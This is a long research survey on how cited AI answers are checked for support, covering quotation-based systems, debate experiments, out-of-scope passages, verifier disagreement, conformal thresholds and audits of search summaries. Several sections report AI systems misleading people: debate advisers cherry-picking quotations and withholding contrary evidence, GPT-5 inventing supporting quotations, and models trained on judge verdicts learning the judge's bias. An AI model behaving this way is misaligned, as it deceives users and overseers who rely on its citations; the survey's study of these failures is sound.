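A pass or fail grade does not show how far an answer has moved from its source. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes that a checker would instead label each claim as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, an induction, or as support that depends on a further assumption. For example, if a source reads "The cat sat on the mat", the claim that the cat is able to sit is a deduction. The claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal.

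They also gave four commercial systems a report on an invented company, Acme, whose total revenue had reached $847.2 million, and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. All four answers were plausibly grounded. One repeated the figure, one quoted part of the surrounding sentence and one rounded the figure. The fourth used a paraphrase that treated "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, which the person asking might not have meant. A question like "Is Acme doing well?" requires much more interpretation, because the answer depends on what counts as doing well.

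The taxonomy is a workshop proposal, and nobody has yet shown that annotators can apply it consistently or that readers find it useful. It could help readers decide which claims to check most carefully. But the Mill Lane citation would be labelled "direct quotation", the label readers are likely to trust most. The labels describe how a claim relates to the words it came from, and a reader also needs to know how those words relate to the rest of the document. Sarkar and colleagues touch on this when they leave open how an interface should present sources that contradict themselves.

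### GopherCite's guarantee and its ratings

Menick and colleagues divided the task into a mechanical part, the quotation, and a human part. GopherCite wrote its claim, a document title and a quotation as one string, separated by special marks. While it wrote the quotation, software restricted it to text that continued an exact passage from a retrieved document. This guaranteed that the quotation matched the source word for word. Pointer-based citations give essentially the same guarantee today.

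Paid human raters saw the question, the claim, the source's title and the quotation, and judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the quotation had to convince them that the whole claim was true. They were also told to mark a claim as unsupported if they knew it was false. This test is stricter than AIS, which does not consider whether the claim is true.

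One set of baselines shows that an accurate quotation often fails to support even a correct answer. The researchers took questions with known correct answers and paired each answer with a passage from the Wikipedia page where it could be found. Raters accepted the pair as plausible and supported 3.5% of the time when the passage was a random sentence, 19.1% when it was the page's first sentence, 51.3% when it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, and 83.5% when it was a paragraph chosen by human annotators.

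GopherCite itself has 280 billion parameters and uses a second model to pick the best of 64 attempts. It scored 80% on these 115 questions and 67% on a set of 121 that asked for longer explanations, though both sets were small. The scores rose to about 90% and 80% when the system could decline the third of questions it was least sure about.

The researchers then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported when they saw the quotation beside each answer, but judged 22.4% of the same answers truthful when they had only a list of known right and wrong answers for comparison. The difference means that at least 36.9% of the answers were judged supported but not truthful.

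The original Gopher model, which answered without quotations, was truthful on 31.0% of the questions. GopherCite scored lower partly because Gopher evaded more questions, and an evasion can count as truthful. Gopher gave an informative answer 82.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for GopherCite.

Some of the untrue answers presumably came from web pages that were mistaken, but Menick and colleagues put more emphasis on quotations that are metaphorical, satirical or about a fictional world. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed this problem. They could tell that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, but the quotation said it did, and their instructions didn't cover slogans.

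Requiring a quotation made the problem worse. Few people write web pages to deny that an energy drink makes wings grow, so the system had little to quote except the slogan, which supports the false answer. It answered the brain question correctly because people had written articles against the myth.

Other true claims can't be supported by a short quotation either. One of the paper's examples is that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Someone would have to check the occupations of every president to support that from sources. Requiring a short quotation for every claim would exclude this one but allow the one about wings.

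The way GopherCite was trained still matters, although the system is old and current models would surely avoid its sillier mistakes. The raters never saw the rest of the page. Their preferences were used to train a reward model, a program that learned to predict those preferences and steered GopherCite's training. The researchers deliberately gave the reward model only the quotation, so that its scores would be based on the same evidence a user has. This training rewards an excerpt that convinces someone who reads nothing else, and a misleading excerpt can do that as well as a fair one. Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotations among the limits of their method, and suggest a second system that looks for quotations against the claim.

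### Debaters with verified quotations

Later experiments tested this suggestion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two language models a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each model argued for its assigned answer. The judge, a person or another model, could not read the story, but both debaters could quote from it. A program labelled a quotation verified only if it matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

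For comparison, other judges had a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The adviser had the same quotation tool.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser with verified quotations | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters with verified quotations | 88% | 76% |

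Checking the quotations can't separate right answers from wrong ones in this setting, because both sides can find genuine sentences to quote. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of those with a single adviser, the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of it. Often this adviser had quoted passages that made its answer plausible and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Judges asked about contrary evidence, usually without success. When none appeared, they could not tell whether the story contained none or the adviser was withholding it.

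Verified quotations are still useful. When the researchers removed them and left only free argument, model judges did worse, because a debater on the wrong side could make things up. The judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and argument together. Lying with exact quotations is evidently harder than lying in one's own words. A quotation tool can't control what a debater leaves out, so the second debater is there to supply it.

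The second debater does not always do this well. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the right answer chose its quotations badly, often leaving out a sentence that would have settled the question. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to show with quotations.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, found much the same. It limited each debater to 250 characters of certified quotation per turn, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one adviser. Of the errors with a human adviser, 52% came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, having two debaters instead of one adviser made no difference to accuracy. Khan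 and colleagues got a better result a few months later, using a newer model and picking the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument.

Both studies used fictional stories, which the judges had no opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, with advisers that could consult reference sources and cite them. Human judges who heard both sides went from 63.2% correct to 70.1%. Those who heard one adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%, so the advice did not help them on average. The effect was larger in the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, citing sources. By the end, the judge still had the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions.

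The experimenters told the advisers which side to take, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. An assistant has no such instructions, although a user who asks "Why is X true?" comes close to giving them. But a grounded answer still resembles the single adviser in form, because one system has read the documents and picks the excerpts, and the reader sees nothing else unless they open the source.

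### True passages about the wrong year or place

A model can also select the wrong passage without anyone steering it. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how six open-weight models handle passages that are true but are about something other than what the question asks. If a question is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, the passage gives the wage on 1 January 2016 and states that date. The dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions of this kind, in which the passage covers a different date or place, or describes a different thing with the same name. One answer option is always that the information is insufficient.

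The test used only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage, so any change in its answer could be attributed to the passage. Given only the out-of-scope passage, the models switched to the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases. OLMo-2-13B raised this average considerably, switching 72.8% of the time, while the other five models switched between 16% and 26% of the time. The rate also varied with the kind of mismatch, from 73.6% for passages about a different thing with the same name to 7.6% for one group of questions about places.

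A string match would pass every one of these passages. A verifier might catch the mismatch if the claim mentions the year. If the answer is only a dollar amount, the year is in the question, and a verifier that doesn't receive the question can't check it.

Even when the models could see the question, they often failed to notice that a passage did not apply to it. In a separate test on a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognized 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable, although every passage stated its own date, place or subject. They still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when answering from a passage they had judged correctly in this test.

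Instructing the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, roughly halved the misled answers, from 29.3% to 15.1%. This was mainly because the models declined to answer 77.9% of these questions, up from 12.2%. Declining was the right response to the instruction, but accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 91.3% when the passage was the right one.

The models were small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the ones that had it. Larger models may well do better. On the other hand, each passage contained a single claim with its scope stated, whereas in a real document the year may appear only in a table heading or on the title page.

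### How often scholars misreport their sources

People make these mistakes too. The usual term is quotation error, which covers any statement, including a paraphrase, that misreports the work it cites. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two audits. Cobb and colleagues examined 3,347 citations in 89 articles from eight prominent psychology journals and classified 81.2% as accurate, so nearly one in five had some fault. Smith and colleagues examined 250 citations in highly regarded journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found an error rate of 25%.

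These rates count minor inaccuracies as well as complete reversals of meaning, so they show little about how often the reversals occur. But since peer-reviewed papers misreport sources this often, it is unreasonable to demand that a system's citations never do. A reference in a scholarly paper is also far more likely to misreport a real work than to cite one that doesn't exist. Topaz and colleagues put the rate of invented references in the biomedical literature at about one in 24,000. That rate and the misreporting rates cover different fields and years, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap between them.

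Many of the errors are subtle. For example, Huang and colleagues tested the claim that Nigerian physicians are the largest group of doctors in the United States trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The cited abstract reported only that their number had *grown* the most. The model checking the citation treated the two statements as equivalent, as a careless author would, and passed the claim.

### How far a wider reading window helps

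If an excerpt misleads because something is missing, the obvious remedy is to have the checker read the paragraph around the quotation or, better still, the whole document.

The reply is right about the Mill Lane entry, because nobody who reads both sentences would accept the figure. A longer excerpt would also include the words "the owners say", the "if" before the ten-percent myth, and the heading that marks an opinion as a dissent.

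The experiments support this for short documents. When Khan and colleagues let the model judge read the story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% when it listened to two debaters instead. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, adding a passage with the right date or place cut the share of misled answers from 29.2% to 0.9%. When the other passage was false, the same addition cut the share of answers that followed it from 75.4% to 21.0%.

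The benefit is much harder to find with long technical documents. Huang and colleagues tested detectors on 222 of the citations that Smith and colleagues had examined, giving the detectors first only the cited paper's abstract and then more of its text. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses things or raises false alarms, averaged over three verdicts: supported, contradicted and impossible to tell. The table shows results for Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose model from 2025.

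| What Qwen-Plus read | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The abstract | 35.9 |
| The abstract and the ten sentences most similar to it | 38.1 |
| The abstract and the ten sentences most similar to the citing sentence | 38.1 |
| The complete paper | 35.1 |

The model scored lowest when given the full paper. Extra text had mixed effects on two smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task. With the ten sentences most similar to the abstract, one rose from 47.5 to 50.7, and the other fell from 48.1 to 44.9. Huang and colleagues conclude that full text can improve detection, but that seems too strong given only 222 citations and differences of a few points in both directions. It is safer to say that these models couldn't make much use of a full paper. Newer models may handle long documents better, but someone would have to test them on citations like these.

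The study's most promising result came from a different way of choosing what to read. A program wrote one imaginary passage that would support the claim and another that would refute it, then searched the paper for real passages resembling either one or the claim itself. Qwen-Plus scored 43.3 with the passages it found. The researchers don't regard their retrieval methods as a significant improvement overall, and on a second dataset, where the correct labels were based on abstracts alone, this one did worse than using the abstract. Still, the first result fits what happened in the debates. A search for passages that resemble the claim will readily find the sentence that gives the headroom as 3.2 metres, but the checker has to look specifically for a withdrawal to find one forty pages later.

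Some of the missing context is outside the cited document. It may be in the user's question, as with the adult dose quoted to the parent of a small child, or in other documents. Menick and colleagues mention a study that looks convincing until one learns that several other teams failed to replicate it. A checker could read the whole study and still pass the claim, because the study itself may give no sign of the problem.

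## How reliable judgments of support are

A verifier can be given the right passage, with every qualification included, and still misjudge whether the passage supports the claim. Most published figures on support come from verifiers, because few researchers can afford to have people read tens of thousands of citations. To interpret those figures, a reader needs to know how often the verifier errs and in which direction.

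### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an assistant writes, "The Mill Lane bridge has 3.2 metres of headroom and carries the branch line to Harcombe," and puts two citations at the end. A typical check has four steps.

1. A program splits the sentence into claims, one about the headroom and one about the branch line. Each has to make sense alone, so the program repeats the name of the bridge in the second.
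2. It pairs each claim with the cited text. Both citations follow the whole sentence, so the program cannot tell which citation belongs to which claim and usually tries both.
3. A model reads each claim with its passage and gives a score, often between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability of support.
4. The program compares the score with a threshold. A score of 0.6 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.7.

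Verifiers that return only yes or no also have a threshold, but it is implicit in their training or in an instruction such as "if in doubt, answer no."

The model in the third step may be a general-purpose language model with written instructions or an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of short texts that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. Entailment models need little computing power but cannot process a long document at once. A common solution is to cut the source into overlapping windows, score each one and keep the highest score. This finds a supporting sentence anywhere in the document, but the score stays the same if a passage outside the highest-scoring window withdraws that statement.

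### Citation recall and citation precision

Many papers report two scores from the ALCE benchmark, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Both scores use an entailment model to judge support one sentence at a time.

Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citations.

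Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is "irrelevant", meaning that its passage alone does not entail the sentence, but the other cited passages together do. All other citations score 1.

In the bridge example, suppose the first passage gives only the headroom and the second only the branch line. Together they entail the sentence, so its recall is 1. Neither is enough alone, but removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported, so both count and precision is 2 out of 2. If the first passage instead gives both facts, recall is still 1, but the second passage counts as irrelevant and precision falls to 1 out of 2, even though a reader might want a second source for the branch line. *ALiiCE* (2024) criticizes ALCE for penalizing such citations and proposes scoring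 each claim in a sentence separately.

Gao and colleagues found that the automatic scores matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The program was weakest at spotting irrelevant citations. People agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" labels, mainly because the entailment model could not recognize partial support. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later researchers have replaced the entailment model with a language model and checked single claims instead of sentences.

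In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that entailment is the wrong test to automate. An entailment check compares a sentence only with the passages cited for it. An answer about inertia gets full marks for citing a science-fiction film script that states the law correctly, even if the system had also retrieved a physics textbook. A citation that supports only part of a sentence may get no credit, even if no better source was available.

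They make three changes. Their evaluator is given the question, the complete answer and every passage the system retrieved. It rates citations from 1 to 5, considering redundancy and the credibility of the source. It also first determines whether a sentence needs a citation. Sentences that restate the question don't need one, and neither do sentences that draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, such as how many calories are left in an Oreo without its filling.

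On 1,000 answers with human ratings, the new measure's ratings of individual sentences had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for the older entailment measure. Some of this improvement was to be expected because the human raters followed guidelines built on the same principles as the new measure. Each rating also combines support and source quality in a single score.

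More seriously, Xu and colleagues' rule about which sentences need a citation exempts facts that the model supplied from its training, since no retrieved passage contains them. The score therefore leaves these sentences out. Annotators put only 3.1% of sentences in this category, but they are the ones a hospital most needs to find if it has restricted its assistant to approved guidelines.

### Five verifiers on the same answers

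In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how changing only the verifier affects a reported error rate. They had four open-weight models answer scientific questions, both directly and with the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that write cited answers from research papers. They then checked the citations with five verifiers.

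The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Differences between the set-ups explain some of this range, but on the same outputs, the strictest verifier still reported three to six times as many unsupported citations as the most lenient one.

Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 citations. AttrScore, a small model trained to judge attribution, flagged 4.3% of them as unsupported. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 6.7%, and DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model, flagged 17.7%. Goo and colleagues measured how well two verifiers agreed on what to flag by doubling the number of citations both flagged and dividing by the total number of flags from the two. The result is 1 if they flag the same citations and 0 if they have none in common. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

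| Pair of verifiers | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 | 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 | 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

The same statistic was between 0.90 and 0.96 for agreement on which citations to pass. These high values are limited evidence of reliability, because when nearly all citations pass, two verifiers will mostly agree on the passes even if they disagree about every doubtful case.

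Strictness explains some of the disagreement on flags. DeBERTa-NLI's 53 flags include 9 of AttrScore's 13, but would include all 13 if DeBERTa-NLI were simply a stricter version of AttrScore. AttrScore and GPT-4o are about equally strict, yet they share only 5 flags. Because the counts are small, the agreement for that pair could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50. Still, two people who used different verifiers from this group to choose citations for human review would get very different lists.

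The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on how much text the verifier checks. Goo and colleagues scored the whole cited passage in windows of 600 characters, so that a supporting sentence could count wherever it appeared. They warn that keeping only the opening of a passage inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Rates from different papers therefore can't be compared unless each paper names its verifier and reports how much text the verifier checked.

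### How much a pass is worth

To find out which verifiers were right, Goo and colleagues used SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages that people had labelled. The test set had 208 pairs, 71 of them unsupported. In the table, recall is the share of supported pairs that a verifier passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs that it rejects. This recall differs from ALCE's citation recall, which measures an answer rather than a verifier.

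| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Neither column gives the number that someone relying on a pass wants, which is the share of passing citations that are supported. That also depends on how many citations were unsupported to begin with. If *b* is that proportion, *r* the recall and *t* the specificity, then:

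> P(supported, given a pass) = *r*(1 − *b*) / [*r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*b*]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 200 of them unsupported, AttrScore would pass 720 of the 800 supported citations and 92 of the 200 unsupported ones, so 89% of the 812 it passes would be supported. DeBERTa-NLI would pass 200 supported citations and 6 unsupported ones, so 97% of those it passes would be supported, but it would reject three quarters of the supported citations (600 of 800).

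Without a verifier, 80% of the citations would have been supported, so AttrScore raises the share by only nine points. DeBERTa-NLI does much better, but only about one in four of its 794 rejections would really be unsupported. For the developer with a vetted collection, *u* in the earlier bound is the chance that a passing claim is unsupported, which here is 11% for AttrScore and 3% for DeBERTa-NLI.

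A weak verifier also looks better when the system it checks produces fewer unsupported citations. If only 50 of the 1,000 citations were unsupported, 97% of the citations AttrScore passed would be supported. AttrScore would be no more accurate, and it would still pass nearly half of the unsupported ones.

These percentages illustrate the calculation, but they are not reliable estimates for a working system. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the good pairs. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the models' citations, but it flagged about 18%. The models' citations were evidently much easier to judge, perhaps because a model that writes from a passage tends to keep the passage's wording. AttrScore's figures are also somewhat inflated, because Goo and colleagues chose its prompt using the same 208 pairs. On 802 other pairs, its recall was 0.94 and its specificity was 0.48.

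This also weakens one of their explanations. They attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, based on the verifiers' low recall on SciFact. Strictness probably did raise the rate, but human annotators did not label the models' own citations, so the true rate for those answers is unknown.

A developer who wants a stricter or more lenient check may be able to change the verifier's threshold instead of replacing the verifier. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI were about equally good at ranking SciFact pairs. Given a random supported pair and a random unsupported pair, each scored the supported pair higher between 87% and 90% of the time. Much of the difference between them in the table comes from their different thresholds.

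### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues choose the threshold with a method called split conformal prediction, which can guarantee that a check catches, say, 90% of unsupported citations. The guarantee holds no matter how accurate the verifier is.

People first collect *n* citations that they know to be unsupported. The verifier scores them, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest, *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍ₙ₎. If α is the share of unsupported citations the developer is willing to miss, the threshold τ is:

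> τ = *s*₍ₖ₎, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The system then flags every citation that scores τ or less.

To see why this works, add one new unsupported citation to the *n* old ones. Assume the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely, and that there are no ties. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The system catches the new citation when it lands in one of the lowest *k* places. So:

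> P(the system flags the new citation) = *k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties don't lower the chance of a catch, because the system also flags scores equal to τ. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 24, and the chance of a catch is 24/26, or about 92%. In simulations of this case, the system caught 92.2%. A simpler rule that used the 90th percentile of the scores, without the correction, caught only 84.8%. With 200 citations, the two rules gave almost the same result.

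The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled citations, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that catches fewer bad citations than promised. It also covers only the share of bad citations caught, so a poor verifier can meet it by flagging nearly everything.

The weakest point is exchangeability, which requires the labelled citations to resemble the ones the system will be used on. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using questions about research papers, where each unsupported pair matched an answer with some other passage from the same paper. These pairs were easy to reject. They scored 0.20 on average, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them. The same threshold caught only 37% of the 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact, in which the passage is about the right subject but contradicts the claim. Those pairs scored 0.50 on average.

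Raising the threshold to 0.83 would restore the 90%, but the system would then flag about 46% of the models' citations for review, compared with 3% to 6% at the lower threshold. Supported SciFact pairs score 0.83 on average, so a threshold that high also flags many good citations. The SciFact contradictions are deliberately hard, and Goo and colleagues expect real errors to fall between the two sets.

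They advise recalibrating on the system's own output by having people label at least 200 of the citations the verifier flagged. As written, this would leave out unsupported citations that the verifier scored too highly to flag, so the new threshold would again be too low. A random sample of all citations avoids the problem but takes more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, people would have to read about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

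When a citation fails, their system also looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim and moves the citation there. This can save a sound claim from rejection. But the new citation shows only that support exists, since the model may never have used that passage. Most of the flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage.

### Judging deep research reports

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC reported support scores of 39% to 77% for the large companies' models. These scores came from a single language-model judge, so the same questions arise about how strict it was and how much it read.

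It is unclear how much of each page the judge that decided on support received. Onweller and colleagues say only that it received the page's content. The judge that decided whether a page was on topic received at most 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, and in their outline of the program both judges receive the same stored text. If the 5,000-character limit applied to both, a figure halfway down a long government report would have counted as unsupported.

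This also matters for their search-depth test, in which support fell as the limit on tool calls rose. More than half of GPT-5.4's total decline had already happened at a limit of 10 calls, where its score was 46%. Even when each model is compared only with itself, the judge's errors could grow with search depth, for example if longer searches turned up longer documents and the judge read only the beginnings. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the researchers' explanation, that models confuse their sources when they have too many, is at least as plausible. Repeating the test with a judge known to read whole pages would help settle the question.

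Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge's strictness after manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they give no error rate. Some of the same team later measured the error rates of eight possible judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built one long report on 25 varied topics and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its claims or their citations. One edit described the Taylor series as a finite sum instead of an infinite one. Others changed a date, reversed a cause and effect, or swapped the citation for a real page on another subject. Six language models proposed labels for the 624 pairs of claim and citation, and a human reviewer checked all of them and settled the disagreements. In the final labels, only 18.4% of the claims were supported by their citations.

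The judges were good at rejecting spoiled claims, including about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the flat negations. They did worse with sound citations, wrongly rejecting between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of them. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their overall scores on support were not statistically distinguishable.

Errors of that size could change how we interpret the deep research results. GPT-5.4 had a support score of 48% in the earlier test. A model with 90% good citations would get the same score from a judge that rejected 47% of good citations and never passed a bad one. This is an extreme case, and nothing indicates that the original judge was so strict, but we can't tell from the published score alone whether the model cited poorly or the judge was too strict.

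The follow-up also has limits. It used a single document, and its errors were planted. Errors that a model makes when it misreads a source may be harder to spot than a changed date. Two of the eight judges had also helped propose the labels.

Leung and colleagues mainly want to use these judges to train models, with each verdict as a reward. A developer can correct a published score for a judge's known bias, but a model trained on the verdicts learns from the bias. If the judge often passes bad citations, the model learns to produce similar ones. If the judge often rejects good citations, the model may learn to cite less.

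Another option is a small model built only for verification. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores on the ClearFacts benchmark of 81 for one such model, MiniCheck-7B, and about 84 for another, ClearCheck-8B. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that had to explain its verdicts in a fixed format, scored 70. But a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. When Yuan and colleagues gave their verifier extra training aimed at its weaknesses, it gained 15 points on one test and lost 12 on another.

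### Real court cases, wrong pages

American lawyers usually cite a case together with a pinpoint, the page that supports their point. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) used pinpoints to create citation errors that were easier or harder to detect. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, assumed they were sound, and either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one (the easy version) or changed only the page number (the hard version). Fourteen model configurations then read the lawyer's paragraph and the text at the cited location, and decided whether the citation supported the point.

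The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute and uses the same legal vocabulary, and the models tended to accept this similarity as support.

A model that catches more wrong pages can be less useful if it also flags many sound citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of the sound citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5.4 caught from 49% to 60% on opinions and from 64% to 82% on briefs, with slightly fewer false alarms.

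Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a page just because it is on topic. Every model caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions, but also flagged more sound citations. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o-mini caught 93% of wrong pages in briefs but flagged 72% of the sound citations.

The explanations that came with the verdicts would sometimes have falsely reassured a lawyer who checked nothing else. In one example, a brief quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that is not on the page. For roughly two thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly"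 said something it did not.

Most of the hard examples contained a direct quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so an ordinary string match would have caught the error. Finding the quoted words on the page shows little about whether the page supports the claim, but not finding them is strong evidence against the citation. A string match is therefore worth running even when a language model has approved the citation.

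Some of the misses may not be real errors, because the new page sometimes also supports the point. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. Lawyers who cite the wrong page of the right case are often careless, and the misrepresentations that courts punish can be different. Still, the test shows that these models recognize the subject of a passage much more easily than they judge what it supports.

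### One claim in nine

In November 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) that about one in nine claims in the AI summaries Google places above its search results lacked support from the cited sources. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, got 7,583 summaries, and split them into 98,020 claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the full extracted text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

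| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The sources support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source addresses it | 7.0% |

The 11% combines the last three labels, but other cutoffs are just as defensible. Counting only contradicted claims gives 2.7%, while counting every claim without direct support gives about 15%. With the labels, readers can choose their own cutoff, which a single pass rate doesn't allow.

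A claim was labelled "omitted" if no source addressed it in the text the researchers could collect. They did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and several other social platforms. Those three alone account for about 13% of the citations, so some "omitted" claims may be based on a video that nobody checked. But a claim could pass if any of a summary's sources supported it, and a typical summary had eight. Onweller and colleagues came closer to a stricter method, which checks each claim against only the source cited beside it. This difference is one reason not to conclude from the two studies that Google's summaries are several times more reliable than deep research reports.

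Xu and colleagues tested their pipeline more thoroughly than most. In 100 summaries, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the program missed 273 facts. About one fact in six therefore never reached the verifier, and nobody knows whether those facts had better or worse support than the rest. Two people also reviewed 100 of the verifier's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted".

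That is good evidence that the verifier was right about the claims it flagged. The evidence that it didn't miss others is much weaker, because it comes from only 20 "clear" verdicts and 20 "vague" ones, with one mistake in each group. Both times the verifier overrated the support, though the claim may still have had some looser support. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, and people would have to check several hundred of the claims that passed to narrow that range. Since "clear" verdicts make up 85% of the total, even a 5% rate of unsupported claims among them would raise the overall figure from 11% to about 15%.

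## When the source is wrong or unsuitable

A verifier that always judged support correctly would still pass false claims, because it doesn't check whether the cited page is correct. Suppose the county's surveyor misread the measuring staff at Mill Lane, so the register lists a clearance of 3.4 metres for a bridge that has only 3.2. An answer that gives 3.4 metres and cites the register would pass every check of provenance and support, but a van 3.3 metres high would hit the bridge.

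A claim drawn from a wrong page can still be true. For example, the mistaken entry also entails that a van 2.5 metres high will fit, which is correct. But in the developer's bound, a better verifier can reduce only *u*, the chance of a mistake about support. It doesn't change *w*, the chance that the cited passage is wrong, which depends on which pages the system cites.

### The sources behind 761,495 citations

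In May 2026, Seo and colleagues released CITETRACE, a large dataset for studying what kinds of pages assistants cite. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose fields such as medicine, law, personal finance, home improvement and programming, where a good answer takes expertise, the question bears on a real decision, and companies have something to gain from the answer. These questions are harder than most that people type into a search box, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use.

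Over 15 days in March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. A program fetched as many of the cited pages as it could, which left 761,495 citations to evaluate.

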